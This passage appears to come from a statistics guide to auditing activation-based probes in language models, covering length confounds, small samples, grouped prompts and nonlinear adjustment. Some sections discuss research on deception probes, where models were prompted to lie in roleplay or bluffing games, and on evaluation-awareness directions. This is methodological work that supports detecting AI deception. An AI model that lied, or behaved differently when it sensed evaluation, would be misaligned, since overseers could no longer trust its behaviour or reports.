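Nadolskis, Pogoncheff and Beyeler (2026), in *Predictor Construction Can Reverse Multimodal Neural Contrasts*, studied brain scans of two people who each viewed 10,000 photographs. They predicted brain activity from a text description of each photograph, then measured how much adding a vision model's features improved the predictions. The descriptions were either captions of about 10 words or spoken narratives of about 41 words. In brain regions that respond to places, the vision features improved predictions more when added to a caption than to a narrative, by .012 in one person and .015 in the other on the correlation scale.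 When the researchers joined four captions to match the narratives' length, the difference reversed to −.031 and −.023.

Four captions also come from four writers and repeat more content, so Nadolskis and colleagues do not attribute the reversal to length alone. They also matched in the other direction by cutting each narrative to the length of its caption. The difference was then about −.12 when they kept the opening words and −.14 when they kept a passage from the middle, even though the word counts were identical.

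Regression could not isolate length either. The narratives ranged from 4 to 211 words, and vision added less for images with longer narratives (correlations of −.05 to −.21, depending on the brain region). Nadolskis and colleagues then ran a regression that also included the type-token ratio, the number of distinct words divided by the total. The effect shifted to the type-token ratio, and the weight on word count became zero or slightly positive. Longer texts repeat more words, so the two measures are collinear, and the researchers conclude only that they cannot separate length from lexical variety. The result does not show that length is harmless. An audit that found the same pattern should test length and lexical variety together as a block.

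Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, used padding to control for prompt length in a study of deception. The study used "residual rank" rather than a direction score. Residual rank is higher when the token vectors of a text vary more outside their eight main directions, and it can rise with length. Nyoma instructed models to give false answers as part of a roleplay, and these prompts were longer than the plain questions that produced honest answers. Nyoma therefore added repeated "Note:" tokens to the front of the honest prompts until the token counts matched. On 20 geography facts and one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, padding raised the average residual rank for honest prompts from .160 to .179, compared with .238 for lies. The ratio of lies to honest answers fell from 1.489 to 1.326, but the lie still had the higher value for all 20 facts.

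Nyoma concludes that the gap is "about deception, not length". The experiment does show that token count alone does not explain the gap. But the padding equalized token counts without equalizing lexical variety. The padding's repeated tokens probably have similar vectors, which would add little to residual rank, whereas the roleplay instructions are varied prose. Every lie also came from the same roleplay template, and no honest answer did, so template and deception are perfectly collinear in this test, and agreement across 20 facts cannot separate them.

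Padding can also disturb the model itself. In another experiment, Nyoma trained a probe for deception on one model family and tested it on others. A probe trained on Qwen2.5-1.5B reached an AUROC of .96 on Phi-3-mini without padding but nearly 0 with it, so the padded probe ranked almost every honest answer as more deceptive than the lies. Nyoma found that Phi-3 was unusually sensitive to the filler and left the result unresolved.

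A better control would put the honest answers in the same kind of prompt as the lies. Nyoma came closer to this with a bluffing game in which the model had to make up its own lie to win. The honest prompts were nearly as long but asked the model to help a teammate. Lies had higher residual rank than honest answers for all 24 facts tested on Qwen2.5-7B and all 11 tested on Phi-3-mini. This is stronger evidence than the padded comparison, although the prompts still differ in what they tell the model to do.

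## Small samples and grouped prompts

The standard errors so far assumed 100 or more independent texts. Many audits have fewer, and often the texts are variations on a handful of prompts. Both problems make every estimate less certain, and a small sample also raises R².

### How R² rises by chance

An irrelevant predictor almost never has a correlation of exactly zero with the scores in a sample, and least squares makes use of whatever correlation it finds. With n − 1 predictors and n texts, the regression fits every score exactly and R² is 1, whatever the predictors measure. If all k predictors are irrelevant, each accounts on average for an equal share of that total:

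expected R² = k / (n − 1)

With 40 prompts, ten irrelevant covariates therefore give an expected R² of 10/39 = .26. About one sample in twenty would give an R² above .43.

Adjusted R² corrects for this:

adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²)(n − 1) / (n − k − 1)

Adjusted R² estimates how much variance the regression would explain if the auditor knew the best weights for the whole population of texts. It is zero when R² is 10/39. Held-out R² is lower still, because it also reflects the error in this sample's weights. The table gives the average values for samples of 40 texts, assuming normally distributed variables.

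| Predictors | R² on the fitted texts | Adjusted R² | Held-out R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten irrelevant covariates | .26 | .00 | −.36 |
| C, L and F from the constructed example | .48 | .44 | .41 |
| C, L, F and ten irrelevant covariates | .63 | .44 | .17 |

The true R² for the last two rows is .453, so the irrelevant covariates raise the fitted R² well above that value and lower the held-out R² well below it.

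The rise also distorts variance partitioning. Removing the ten irrelevant covariates as a block would lower R² by about .14 on average, about as much as the concept's true unique variance of .141. An auditor who compared the two blocks on 40 texts without a correction might wrongly conclude that the nuisances matter as much as the concept.

Adjusted R² corrects only for the number of predictors in the final regression. Suppose an auditor tries 100 independent, irrelevant text statistics on 40 texts and keeps the one that correlates best with the score. Its R² will typically be about .18, and the adjusted value is still about .15, because the correction is based on one predictor instead of 100. Testing the statistic on held-out texts would expose the problem, as long as the auditor did not use those texts to pick it.

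### Intervals for partial correlations

The usual interval for a correlation relies on a transformation by the statistician Ronald Fisher. A sample correlation has a skewed distribution when the true correlation is far from zero, but the transformed value is close to normal, with a spread that hardly depends on the true correlation:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

standard error of z = 1 / √(n − g − 3)

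Here g is the number of nuisance variables held fixed. The auditor adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors and converts both ends of the interval back to correlations with r = (e²ᶻ − 1) / (e²ᶻ + 1).

In the constructed example, the partial correlation between the score and the concept, controlling for length and formatting, is .453, which gives a z of .488. With 40 texts the standard error is 1/√35 = .169, so the interval is .157 to .819 for z and .16 to .67 for the correlation. The last column below shows how the interval changes with the number of texts and controls.

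| Texts | Controls | 95% interval for a partial correlation of .453 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2 | .16 to .67 |
| 40 | 10 | .11 to .70 |
| 40 | 30 | −.25 to .84 |
| 400 | 2 | .37 to .53 |

With 40 texts and two controls, the auditor can be fairly confident that the score follows the concept but can't tell a weak relation from a strong one. Using ten controls instead of two reduces precision only slightly. With 30 controls, only seven degrees of freedom remain in the formula, and the interval includes zero.

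The formula assumes that the variables are jointly normal and the texts are independent. A yes/no concept label violates joint normality, so a bootstrap interval is a useful check in that case. Grouped prompts violate independence, which is usually a more serious problem.

### When correlations stabilize

Schönbrodt and Perugini (2013), in *At what sample size do correlations stabilize?*, studied the same problem by tracking an estimate as data come in. They began with a correlation between two questionnaire scales that was .69 after 20 participants (p < .001) and .26 after 274. With participants in their original order, the estimate stayed within .10 of its final value only from the 161st participant onwards.

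They then simulated populations of a million cases with true correlations from .1 to .7 and drew 100,000 samples of 1,000 cases from each. For every sample they recalculated the correlation after each new case, starting at 20, and recorded the point after which it stayed within a set distance of the true correlation. This table shows how many cases it took for 80% of the samples to reach that point.

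| True correlation | Within .10 | Within .20 |
|---|---|---|
| .2 | 238 | 57 |
| .4 | 181 | 43 |
| .6 | 104 | 25 |

Because the average published effect in personality and social psychology is about .21, they recommended sample sizes approaching 250. Skewed distributions and moderately heavy tails barely changed the results.

The paper describes a tolerance in units of Fisher's z, but a misplaced parenthesis in the original code made the simulation apply it to the correlation itself. The corrected code, which nicebread published as *corEvol*, runs both versions. With the tolerance in units of z, about 260 cases are needed whatever the true correlation, because the spread of z hardly depends on it. The correction to the paper argues for keeping the tolerance in units of the correlation, so the published recommendation stands.

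Auditors can apply these figures to partial correlations by adding one text per control, because a partial correlation with g controls varies about as much as an ordinary correlation from g fewer texts. By the table, a partial correlation of about .45 would need between 145 and 185 texts to settle within .10. Even 250 texts don't guarantee precision, since a correlation of .21 from that many texts has an interval of .09 to .33. An auditor with a fixed set of texts learns more from the interval than from a general threshold, particularly one based on typical effects in another field.

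### Unstable rankings

Differences between R² values have sampling error too, and the differences that decide a ranking can be tiny. Length's complete dominance of formatting depends on a difference of .003, which has a standard error of about .021 with 200 texts, seven times the difference. The ranking therefore holds in only about half of the bootstrap samples. The standard error falls with the square root of the number of texts, so it would take roughly 40,000 texts for the difference to reach two standard errors. Length's lead in the empty model is .0525, with a standard error of about .04, and it persists in about nine out of ten bootstrap samples.

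Even a ranking that persists in most bootstrap samples may be wrong. Bootstrap samples come from the observed texts, so if length happened to do well in those texts, it will do well in most of the resamples. *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking* (2009) describes the bootstrapped ranks as "anchored" to the observed ones, which makes the uncertainty look too small. If two predictors were tied in the population, about one sample in ten would put one of them ahead in at least 95% of its resamples. The paper also studies resampling each item separately, but that would not work in an audit because it would destroy the correlations between the nuisance variables.

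Intervals for the shares are often more informative than a reproducibility percentage for the ranks. *Relative Importance for Linear Regression in R* (Grömping) calls the bootstrap intervals in the relaimpo package exploratory. *Shapley value confidence intervals for attributing variance explained* (Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen, 2020) derives intervals for general dominance from a formula and finds that they are faster to compute and perform better than bootstrap intervals. The derivation assumes a roughly elliptical joint distribution, such as the normal. A yes/no concept label doesn't fit that assumption, so bootstrap intervals are the natural choice for most audits.

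### Scoring the texts that built the direction

How far a direction fits chance features of the texts that built it is easy to calculate for pure noise. Suppose each activation has 4,096 independent coordinates with a standard deviation of 1, and the concept has no effect on any of them. A researcher builds a difference-of-means direction from 20 prompts per class. In each coordinate, the difference between the class averages is not quite zero, with a variance of 1/20 + 1/20 = .1. The squared length of the difference vector adds up these small errors:

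‖d‖² ≈ 4,096 × .1 = 410

‖d‖ ≈ 20

The two classes' average scores differ by exactly ‖d‖, and within each class the scores have a standard deviation of about 1. The direction therefore separates its own training texts by about 20 standard deviations, though its expected AUROC on new texts would be .5. The gap would still be 5.7 standard deviations with 250 prompts per class, and would fall to 1 with 8,192 per class.

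The chance gap follows the class labels, so the correlation between score and concept on these 40 texts would be about .995. If length is unrelated to the labels, adjusting for it gives a partial correlation that is practically the same, and the direction passes the audit.

Real activations have fewer effective dimensions because their coordinates are correlated and a few patterns carry much of the variance. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along uncorrelated directions, then the separation for m prompts per class is roughly

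√(2D / m), where D = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

D equals 4,096 when all the variances are equal, and is much smaller when a few dominate. With 20 prompts per class:

| Effective dimensions D | Separation of training texts | AUROC on training texts |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 20 standard deviations | 1.00 |
| 100 | 3.2 | .99 |
| 20 | 1.4 | .84 |

Even 20 effective dimensions would be enough for a meaningless direction to reach an AUROC that many researchers would report as a success.

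Testing on separate texts solves this problem. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) built its directions from only 16 pairs of prompts but scored them on four other datasets. It also compared each correlation with the one from a random direction of the same length. This helps because some statistics, such as estimates of mutual information, come out above zero in small samples even for unrelated variables. But a random direction isn't fitted to any texts, so the comparison doesn't measure how much fitting a direction to its training texts raises its score on them. An auditor can check that by shuffling the class labels, rebuilding the direction from them, and scoring the same texts again.

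### Choosing the layer on the same data

Picking the best layer is another way of fitting the data. Suppose the direction is useless at every layer and the auditor tests it on 20 new texts per class. Each layer's AUROC then varies around .5 with a standard deviation of .092. If 32 layers gave independent results, the best of them would average about .69. Neighbouring layers give similar results, so there are fewer independent attempts. With eight, the best would average about .63.

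Noël measured this kind of floor for evaluation-awareness scores published in Manek's study of how such scores change with model size. Each score was the largest distance of the AUROC from .5 at any layer. Noël kept the prompts, the averaging and the choice of layer, but randomly flipped the sign of each pair's difference before averaging, so the direction no longer had a consistent meaning. Across four models and two ways of rendering the prompts, the resulting directions scored between 70% and 116% of the published values.

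The floor was this high partly because of the choice of layer, and probably also because the two classes of test prompts differed so much in wording that many arbitrary directions would separate them. It also depended on whether the instruction was in the system prompt or the user's turn, which the original study's released code did not specify. The smallest model's published value of .211 was about two standard deviations above the floor of .148 obtained with the instruction in the system prompt, but about equal to the floor of .206 obtained with it in the user's turn.

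The best layer is often less stable than its score. When Noël resampled the test items, the best layer moved across 26% of the model's layers in the median case and 83% in the most extreme, because the AUROC was nearly flat around its peak. A claim that a concept is located at a particular depth needs the distribution of the best layer over resamples, since a single best layer may be due to chance.

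An unbiased accuracy figure requires a third set of texts, separate from those used to build the direction and those used to choose the layer. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026) used 2,472 prompt–response pairs to build candidate directions at every layer and at five token positions, and another 624 to compare them. The chosen direction's accuracy on those 624 pairs is biased upward because it is the best of many candidates' scores. When texts are scarce, cross-validation can serve the same purpose as a third set if the auditor repeats the choice of layer inside every fold.

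### How many prompts a group is worth

Suppose an audit has 400 prompts made from 40 templates, with ten prompts per template. Prompts from the same template share wording and tend to have similar scores, so the tenth prompt adds less information than the first. The intraclass correlation, written ρ, is the correlation between two prompts from the same group. The variance of an average over groups of m prompts is larger than for independent prompts by a factor called the design effect:

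design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With ρ = .5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × .5 = 5.5, so 400 prompts count as 400 / 5.5 ≈ 73 independent prompts. Using 73 instead of 400 in the Fisher formula widens the interval for the partial correlation of .453 from .37–.53 to about .25–.62.

That calculation applies to an average, or to a concept that is constant within each template. For a regression weight, the design effect also depends on how the predictor varies within groups. If ρ_C is the intraclass correlation of the concept and ρ_e that of the regression's errors, it is approximately

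1 + (m − 1) ρ_C ρ_e

When every template is either honest or dishonest throughout, ρ_C is 1 and the full design effect applies, so grouping reduces precision. Grouping can increase precision when the concept varies within groups. If each group is a matched pair with one honest and one dishonest prompt, ρ_C is −1. With ρ_e = .5, the design effect is 1 − .5 = .5, so 400 prompts in 200 pairs give as precise an estimate of the effect of honesty as 800 unrelated prompts.

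Adding more prompts to the same templates soon stops helping, so the auditor needs more templates. With 100 prompts for each of the 40 templates, the total of 4,000 would count as only about 79 independent prompts, and adding more could never raise that above 40 / .5 = 80.

Noël's results show the same limit in practice. Noël tried to rank four models from one family by evaluation awareness, using 36 framings (six ways of announcing an evaluation crossed with six ways of suggesting ordinary use). Noël measured reliability with the generalizability coefficient, the share of the variance in measured differences between models that reflects stable differences between them. A common standard is .80. With one framing and one set of items, the coefficient was only .018. Unlimited items would have raised it to .021, whereas unlimited framings would have raised it to .541. The ranking changed with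 the framing, so testing more items under the same framing could not settle it. These estimates are rough because they come from only four models, but the coefficient also fell far short of .80 in two other model families.

### Resampling whole groups

The bootstrap can account for grouping by resampling whole groups instead of single prompts. With 40 templates of ten prompts each, the auditor draws 40 templates at random with replacement, keeps all ten prompts for each draw, and reruns the whole analysis, including the regressions on the nuisance variables. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results forms the interval. This works for partial correlations, unique variances and dominance shares. With only five or ten groups, the interval tends to be too narrow because so few groups cannot represent the variety in the population.

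*Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?* (2026) used this method in a study where a language model answered as up to 100 simulated people. Every persona appeared in every condition, so its answers across conditions were related. The researchers interpolated between the tested steering strengths to estimate the strength that would match the effect of a real prompt, then resampled whole personas 5,000 times to get an interval. Such an estimate would have no simple formula for its error.

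Repeated runs of one prompt also form a group. *Discovering Machine Correlates of Consciousness* (2026) ran 20 emotional and 20 neutral prompts eight times each, for 320 trials. If runs of the same prompt correlated at .9, these would count as about 44 independent trials. To test whether a few prompts drove the result, the researchers drew random subsets of 22 to 40 prompts, kept all eight runs of each, and measured how well a clustering algorithm separated emotional from neutral trials. Accuracy stayed between .602 and .609, with a standard deviation of at most .019 across draws.

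The standard deviation falls to zero at 40 prompts because every draw then contains the same prompts, as the paper acknowledges, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy would vary with 40 new prompts. Drawing 40 prompts with replacement would estimate that variation. If the .019 belongs to the smallest subsets, the standard error for 40 new prompts is probably about .02, so the accuracy is still well above .5.

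Paraphrases of one prompt should also stay in the same cross-validation fold, because otherwise the test texts are not fully new. When Noël kept repeated prompts in the same fold, the AUROC of the word-count classifier changed only from .994 to .993, since five of the 400 items were repeats. The difference could be large in a dataset of 40 templates with ten paraphrases each.

### Pooled and within-group association

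Grouping can also change the estimate itself. A pooled correlation, computed over all texts regardless of group, combines the correlation between group averages with the correlation inside groups. Let a_S be the share of the score's variance that lies between groups, which statisticians write as η², and a_C the same share for the concept. Then

pooled r = √(a_S a_C) × r between groups + √[(1 − a_S)(1 − a_C)] × r within groups

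Suppose half of the variance of each variable lies between templates. If the template averages correlate .80 and the variables are uncorrelated within every template, the pooled correlation is .5 × .80 = .40. An auditor would see a fairly strong association, but knowing which of two prompts from the same template was more honest would not help predict which scored higher. If the template averages correlate −.60 and the prompts within templates correlate .60, the pooled correlation is zero. Robinson warned in 1950 against inferring one kind of correlation from the other, a mistake statisticians call the ecological fallacy.

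Fixed effects, the 0/1 group indicators described earlier for matched pairs, remove the differences between groups. Walsh and Barkett's within-pair correlation of .072 between projection and wager is an example with groups of two. In the example with 40 templates, the indicators use 39 of about 400 degrees of freedom, which hardly affects the interval.

Fixed effects cannot estimate the effect of a concept that never varies within a group. If each template contains only honest or only dishonest prompts, the template indicators predict the concept exactly. Fixed effects also give each group its own average score but assume that the score rises with the concept at the same rate in every group. If that rate differs between templates, the auditor should estimate it separately for each one, or at least resample whole templates to compute the confidence interval.

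### Fifteen African languages

*Structure, Association, and Decision Value* (Ogunade, 2026), a study of multilingual models, shows how much pooling can mislead. It examines whether a model's activations reveal which questions are worth sending to a more expensive model. The task was natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The test set had 600 examples in each of 15 African languages, 9,000 in total.

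Ogunade computed three statistics from the token vectors of each example. Angular dispersion is zero when all the vectors point the same way and rises as they spread out. Effective rank is roughly the number of dimensions the vectors occupy. Spectral concentration is the share of their variance along the direction in which they vary most. The outcome was how much the probability of the correct answer rose when the expensive model replaced the cheap one. All the correlations were rank-based and controlled for the cheap model's confidence, the number of tokens, and how much the tokenizer had split words into pieces.

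| Statistic | Share of variance between languages | Pooled | Within languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angular dispersion, layer 8 | .757 | +.296 | +.061 |
| Effective rank, layer 12 | .040 | −.009 | −.127 |
| Spectral concentration, layer 12 | .031 | +.044 | +.099 |

Angular dispersion looked like the best predictor in the pooled data, but its correlation fell to about a fifth once language was controlled for. Three quarters of its variance was between languages, so it mostly identified the language, and the benefit of the expensive model also differed between languages. Effective rank looked useless in the pooled data but had the strongest association of the three within languages, so screening the statistics by pooled correlation would have kept the wrong one.

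Differences between language averages probably explain only part of the change for effective rank. Effective rank varies so little between languages that, by the formula above, those differences could have moved its correlation only from −.127 to about −.045. The rest may come from the controls, since the pooled analysis fits one slope for token count across all languages, while the within-language analysis fits 15.

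Ogunade calculated the within-language figures by converting each language's partial correlation to Fisher's z and averaging the 15 values with weights of n − g − 3. The interval for effective rank, −.147 to −.106, is narrow because the calculation treats all 8,910 remaining degrees of freedom as information about one correlation shared by all the languages. The correlation was negative in 12 of the 15 languages, so a new language might well give a quite different value. Within languages, effective rank was almost unrelated (−.027) to whether the expensive model changed a wrong answer into a right one or the reverse. None of the signals Ogunade tested made it worthwhile to choose between the models example by example.

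The study also compares two resampling methods. One model was .022 more accurate than another over the 9,000 examples. Resampling single examples gave an interval of .009 to .035, which suggests a real difference. Resampling languages, and then examples within them, gave −.035 to .083. The second interval is 4.5 times as wide, which corresponds to a design effect of about 21. With 600 examples per language, an intraclass correlation of .03 is enough to produce an effect of that size. Ogunade rejected the narrower interval because the question was which model is better across languages, and the sample contained only 15 languages.

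Statistics computed from activations can also form groups. Ogunade tested 27 of them, from three models, three layers and three formulas, to see whether those with more variance between languages were more inflated by pooling. The rank correlation across all 27 was .415, with a permutation p-value of .032. But the correlation was .917 for the nine statistics from one model and .133 for the nine from each of the other two models. The permutation test had treated the 27 as independent, and a bootstrap interval of −.031 to .737 included zero, so Ogunade withdrew the claim.

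## Nonlinear nuisance effects and effects that change between datasets

A linear regression assumes that the score changes with length at a constant rate, and that this rate is the same in every dataset. If either assumption is wrong, an auditor can adjust for the right nuisance variable and still leave much of its effect in the result.

### A counterexample

Let L be log length on a standard scale, with a normal distribution. Suppose that the score and the concept rating depend on it in the same curved way:

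S = L² + noise

C = L² + separate noise

Each noise term has a variance of 2 and is independent of everything else. The variance of L² is also 2, so S and C each have a variance of 4, and their covariance is 2. Their correlation is 2/4 = .50, all of which comes from length.

Linear adjustment for L removes none of the correlation that L² creates between S and C. The covariance of L with L² is the average of L³, which is zero because the positive and negative values cancel. Regressing S or C on L therefore gives a slope of zero, and the residuals are the original variables. An auditor would wrongly report that the score correlates .50 with the concept at a fixed length. Adjusting for L² leaves only the noise in each variable, and the partial correlation is zero.

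### Plausible shapes

Real length effects are unlikely to be this symmetrical, but they may well level off. Suppose an effect rises with log length up to the average length and then stays flat. It supplies half the variance of both S and C, which are otherwise unrelated, so their raw correlation is again .50. A straight line captures 73% of the effect's variance, leaving a partial correlation of .21 given L. With 400 texts, that correlation would almost always be statistically significant.

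Adjusting for a nuisance variable on the wrong scale can also leave a spurious correlation. Suppose that log length has a linear effect that explains half the variance of S and half the variance of C, but the auditor adjusts for the raw token count. The partial correlation is then .29 instead of zero if log length has a standard deviation of 1, and .11 if the standard deviation is .5.

Sentiment can matter through its strength rather than its sign. In *Is Sentiment Banana-Shaped?*, Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues (2026) studied about 10,000 English sentences that people had rated for valence (how positive they are) and arousal (how intense they are). Arousal was uncorrelated with valence but rose with its absolute value, the distance from neutral. The pattern held when they replaced the human ratings with projections onto difference-of-means directions. An auditor who checked an arousal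 direction against a signed sentiment score would therefore probably conclude that sentiment was irrelevant.

The arrangement of the sentiment vectors suggests how such a curve could appear in other directions. Lyngbaek and colleagues compared the average embeddings of negative, neutral and positive sentences, and the neutral average lay to one side of the line between the other two. A direction that points partly towards that side would score neutral texts higher than both positive and negative ones. The study used one sentence-embedding model, so a chat model's activations may be arranged differently.

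Nuisances can also interact. For example, bullet points might affect the score only in long texts, which adds a product term, L × F. If L and F are standardized and jointly normal, this product is uncorrelated with both, so a regression on L and F removes none of it. In the constructed example, where L and F correlate .80, L² and F² together would account for 95% of the product's variance. Adding the squares to the regression would therefore remove most of an interaction, but the auditor could hardly tell an interaction from two separate curved effects.

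### When curvature biases the concept's weight

A curved length effect in the score does not always affect the conclusion about the concept. Write g(L) for the effect of length on the score and m(L) for the average concept rating at length L. With L as the only nuisance, the error in the concept's weight is

bias = average of [g(L) − best line for g] × [m(L) − best line for m] / variance of e_C

where e_C is the residual from the linear regression of C on L. In the counterexample, both brackets equal L² − 1, the average of their product is 2, and the variance of e_C is 4. The bias is .50, which is the whole weight that a regression on C and L would give the concept.

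The bias is zero if either bracket is zero at every length. An auditor who has balanced the prompts so that the average rating is the same at every length can therefore use a straight line for length even if the score depends on length nonlinearly. A straight line is riskier with a yes/no label, because the label's average at a given length is a probability, which must stay between 0 and 1 and so cannot follow a sloping line indefinitely. The auditor should therefore check for curvature in the regression of the concept on the nuisances as well as in the regression of the score.

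### Checking for curvature

A partial-residual plot shows the shape of one predictor's effect. For length, the auditor takes each text's residual from the full regression, adds back b_L × L, and plots the result against L. If the effect is linear, the points scatter around a straight line with slope b_L. In the counterexample they form a U only half as deep as the true one, because the regression attributes the other half to the concept rating. Plotting residuals from a regression without the concept shows the full depth.

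When the points are noisy, binned residuals are easier to read than individual ones. The auditor sorts the texts by length, divides them into perhaps ten equal groups, and averages the residuals in each. If the line fits, about 95% of the averages should lie within two standard errors of zero. For the effect that levels off at the average length, the averages for the shortest and longest groups fall below zero and those for the middle groups fall above it. The average for the longest group would typically be about 4.9 standard errors below zero with 400 texts, but only about 1.5 with 40. With 40 texts, the auditor would therefore probably miss the poor fit.

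Ramsey's RESET (1969) adds powers of the predicted score, usually Ŝ² and Ŝ³, to the regression and gives a single p-value for whether they improve the fit. When length is the only predictor, adding Ŝ² is equivalent to adding L², so RESET tests directly for a curve. When the concept is also in the regression, the test can lose much of its power. In the counterexample, Ŝ² is then mostly the square of the concept rating, and with normal noise it raises R² by .0625, while L² would raise it by .25. With 40 texts, F would typically be about 3.3 for Ŝ² and 18 for L², against a 5% threshold of about 4.1. A significant RESET also doesn't identify which predictor causes the problem.

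### Logs, splines and additive models

Taking the logarithm of length is the simplest remedy because it adds no columns to the regression. It works when each doubling of length has the same effect, but does not help if the effect stops at some length.

A spline can fit such a change. The simplest kind adds a column that is zero below a chosen length k, called a knot, and L − k above it, so the slope can change at k. One such column with its knot at the average length removes the levelling-off effect completely. Smoother versions join cubic curves at several knots. A natural cubic spline, which is straight beyond its outermost knots, needs four columns for five knots. The auditor should add and test these columns together.

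An additive model gives each nuisance variable its own curve:

S = a + bC + f₁(L) + f₂(F) + error

Software estimates f₁ and f₂ with a penalty on roughness, so the data determine how much each curve bends. Additive models leave out interactions unless the auditor adds a joint term in L and F. Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2016) note in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters* that an additive model's estimate of the concept's weight equals the true weight only when the true nuisance effect is additive. Otherwise, it is the concept's weight in the best additive approximation.

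Modeling nuisance variables with splines only slightly reduces the precision of the concept's partial correlation. With 40 texts, replacing two linear nuisance terms with two four-column splines would widen the 95% interval for a partial correlation of .453 from .16–.67 to about .12–.69. The extra spline columns have a much larger effect on R², which they inflate, so a variance partition needs held-out texts or an adjusted R².

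### Cross-fitting step by step

If the auditor has many nuisance variables or doesn't know the shape of their effects, a machine-learning method such as a random forest (an average of many decision trees) can estimate the shape. Chernozhukov and colleagues identify two ways this can bias the estimate of the concept's weight.

Flexible methods smooth their estimates to limit noise, so they usually underestimate the nuisance effect. If an auditor subtracts the estimated length effect from the score and regresses the result on the original concept rating, the regression attributes the missed part of the length effect to the concept. In a simulation by Chernozhukov and colleagues, an estimator of this kind was badly biased even though the true nuisance effect was smooth and depended on only a few variables. Residualizing the concept rating on length as well reduces the bias to a product of the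 errors in the two length regressions. If each regression misses a tenth of the length effect, about a hundredth of the covariance due to length remains.

The other bias comes from overfitting. A forest whose trees grow until every text has its own leaf partly memorizes each score, including the part due to the concept. Its residuals on the same texts are then too small and no longer independent of the model's errors. Cross-fitting avoids this by predicting each text with models fitted on other texts:

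1. Divide the texts at random into five folds, keeping all prompts from one template together.
2. Set one fold aside. On the other four, fit one model that predicts S from the nuisance variables and another that predicts C from them.
3. Predict S and C for the texts in the fold set aside, and subtract the predictions from the actual values to get e_S and e_C.
4. Repeat with each fold in turn, so that every text has both residuals.
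5. Pool the residuals from all the folds and compute the concept's weight and its standard error:

b_C = Σ e_C e_S / Σ e_C²

standard error = √(Σ e_C² u²) / Σ e_C², where u = e_S − b_C e_C

With grouped prompts, the auditor sums e_C u within each template before squaring. Chernozhukov and colleagues found that four or five folds worked better than two in many examples, and they generally recommend pooling the folds rather than averaging separate estimates. Their method, double machine learning, is the flexible counterpart of regressing residuals on residuals in ordinary linear regression.

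Evaluating the direction still requires held-out texts, because cross-fitting the nuisance models does not remove the chance difference between the classes in the texts used to compute the direction.

The results also depend on analysis choices that the data do not determine. *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2025) reanalyses a study of how quickly workers on an online platform take up jobs at different rates of pay. The nuisance variables included the text of the job descriptions. Reasonable machine-learning methods gave estimates that differed enough to change the economic conclusion. The random division into folds adds some variation. An auditor should therefore repeat the analysis with several methods and several random divisions, and report the range.

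That study used the full text as a nuisance variable, which would be a mistake in most audits. A job description does not determine pay, but an honesty label usually depends on the text. If a model could predict the label perfectly from the text, controlling for the text would leave no variation in the concept, and its effect could not be estimated.

### The generalised covariance measure

Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, built a significance test from the same residuals. For each text, multiply the two residuals to get R = e_S × e_C. The test statistic is

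T = √n × (average of R) / (standard deviation of R)

If the score and the concept are independent given the nuisances, and the two regressions are accurate enough, T is approximately standard normal. An auditor rejects conditional independence at the 5% level when T is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

The usual test for a partial correlation instead divides by the product of the two residuals' standard deviations. This understates the variance of R when both variables become noisier at the same lengths. Shah and Peters give the example S = L × noise and C = L × separate noise, where L and both noise terms are standard normal, and S and C are independent at any given length. The true variance of R is then three times the value used in the test, so in large samples the test would reject at the 5% level about 26% of the time.

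The two regressions must be accurate enough that the product of their mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n. For example, if each mean squared error is 1% of the corresponding residual variance, the resulting bias could shift T by up to about 0.2 with 400 texts and up to about 1 with 10,000. A large audit therefore needs more accurate nuisance models than a small one.

Shah and Peters usually recommend fitting the regressions on the same texts used for the test, because predictions for new texts have larger errors and can produce more false positives. This is compatible with the case for cross-fitting, because their argument concerns behaviour when the score and the concept are unrelated, whereas Chernozhukov and colleagues want an unbiased estimate of an effect that may exist. The choice should make little difference for splines with a few columns, but cross-fitting is safer for a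 forest that can memorize the texts.

The test can also miss real relations, because it measures only the average covariance of the residuals. If a direction correlated positively with honesty in short texts and equally negatively in long ones, the average could be zero. Plotting e_S against e_C separately for short and long texts would show the two opposite relations.

### Why no test works for every distribution

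Shah and Peters also proved a limit on all such tests, which holds at any sample size and significance level. For example, if a test rejects at most 5% of the time under every continuous distribution in which S and C are independent given the nuisances, then it also rejects at most 5% of the time under every continuous distribution in which they are not. Such a test detects dependence no better than ignoring the data and rejecting at random 5% of the time.

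The proof starts from a distribution in which S and C are related at a fixed length, then encodes the value of C in the far decimal digits of L. A log length of 5.01 might become 5.0100007 for a rating of 7. The exact value of the new L determines C, so C adds no information about S, and the two are conditionally independent given the new L. But the altered data are practically identical to the original data, so any test must reject about as often on one as on the other.

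Ordinary tests of whether two variables are related do not have this problem, because shuffling one variable gives a valid reference distribution. The theorem also depends on the nuisance being continuous. If the nuisance took only two values, the auditor could test whether S and C are related within each group. Token counts are whole numbers, but few texts in a sample of 400 may share the same count. Sorting texts into length bands helps only partly, since texts within a band still differ in length. The problem remains when the concept label is yes/no.

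Shah and Peters illustrated the theorem with two variables that were related only because both depended on the same wavy function of the nuisance. They ran their own test, using boosted regression trees (trees added one after another to correct earlier errors), on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 cases. At each sample size, they could make the function wavy enough to push the false positive rate above 5%.

An audit can therefore show that a score tracks the concept only by assuming that the effect of length is smooth enough for the chosen regression to capture. This assumption is often reasonable, since it would be surprising if a score changed sharply with every extra token. Jumps are more plausible where a model cuts off long inputs or where a dataset combines two sources with different typical lengths. The auditor should state the assumption and check the places where it might fail.

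### Flexibility with few texts

With a small sample, cross-fitted machine learning can adjust too little. With 40 texts and five folds, each model trains on only 32 texts. If a strongly regularized model finds no reliable pattern in them, it predicts roughly the average for every text, so the residuals are almost the original variables minus their means. The auditor then reports something close to the raw correlation as if it had been flexibly adjusted.

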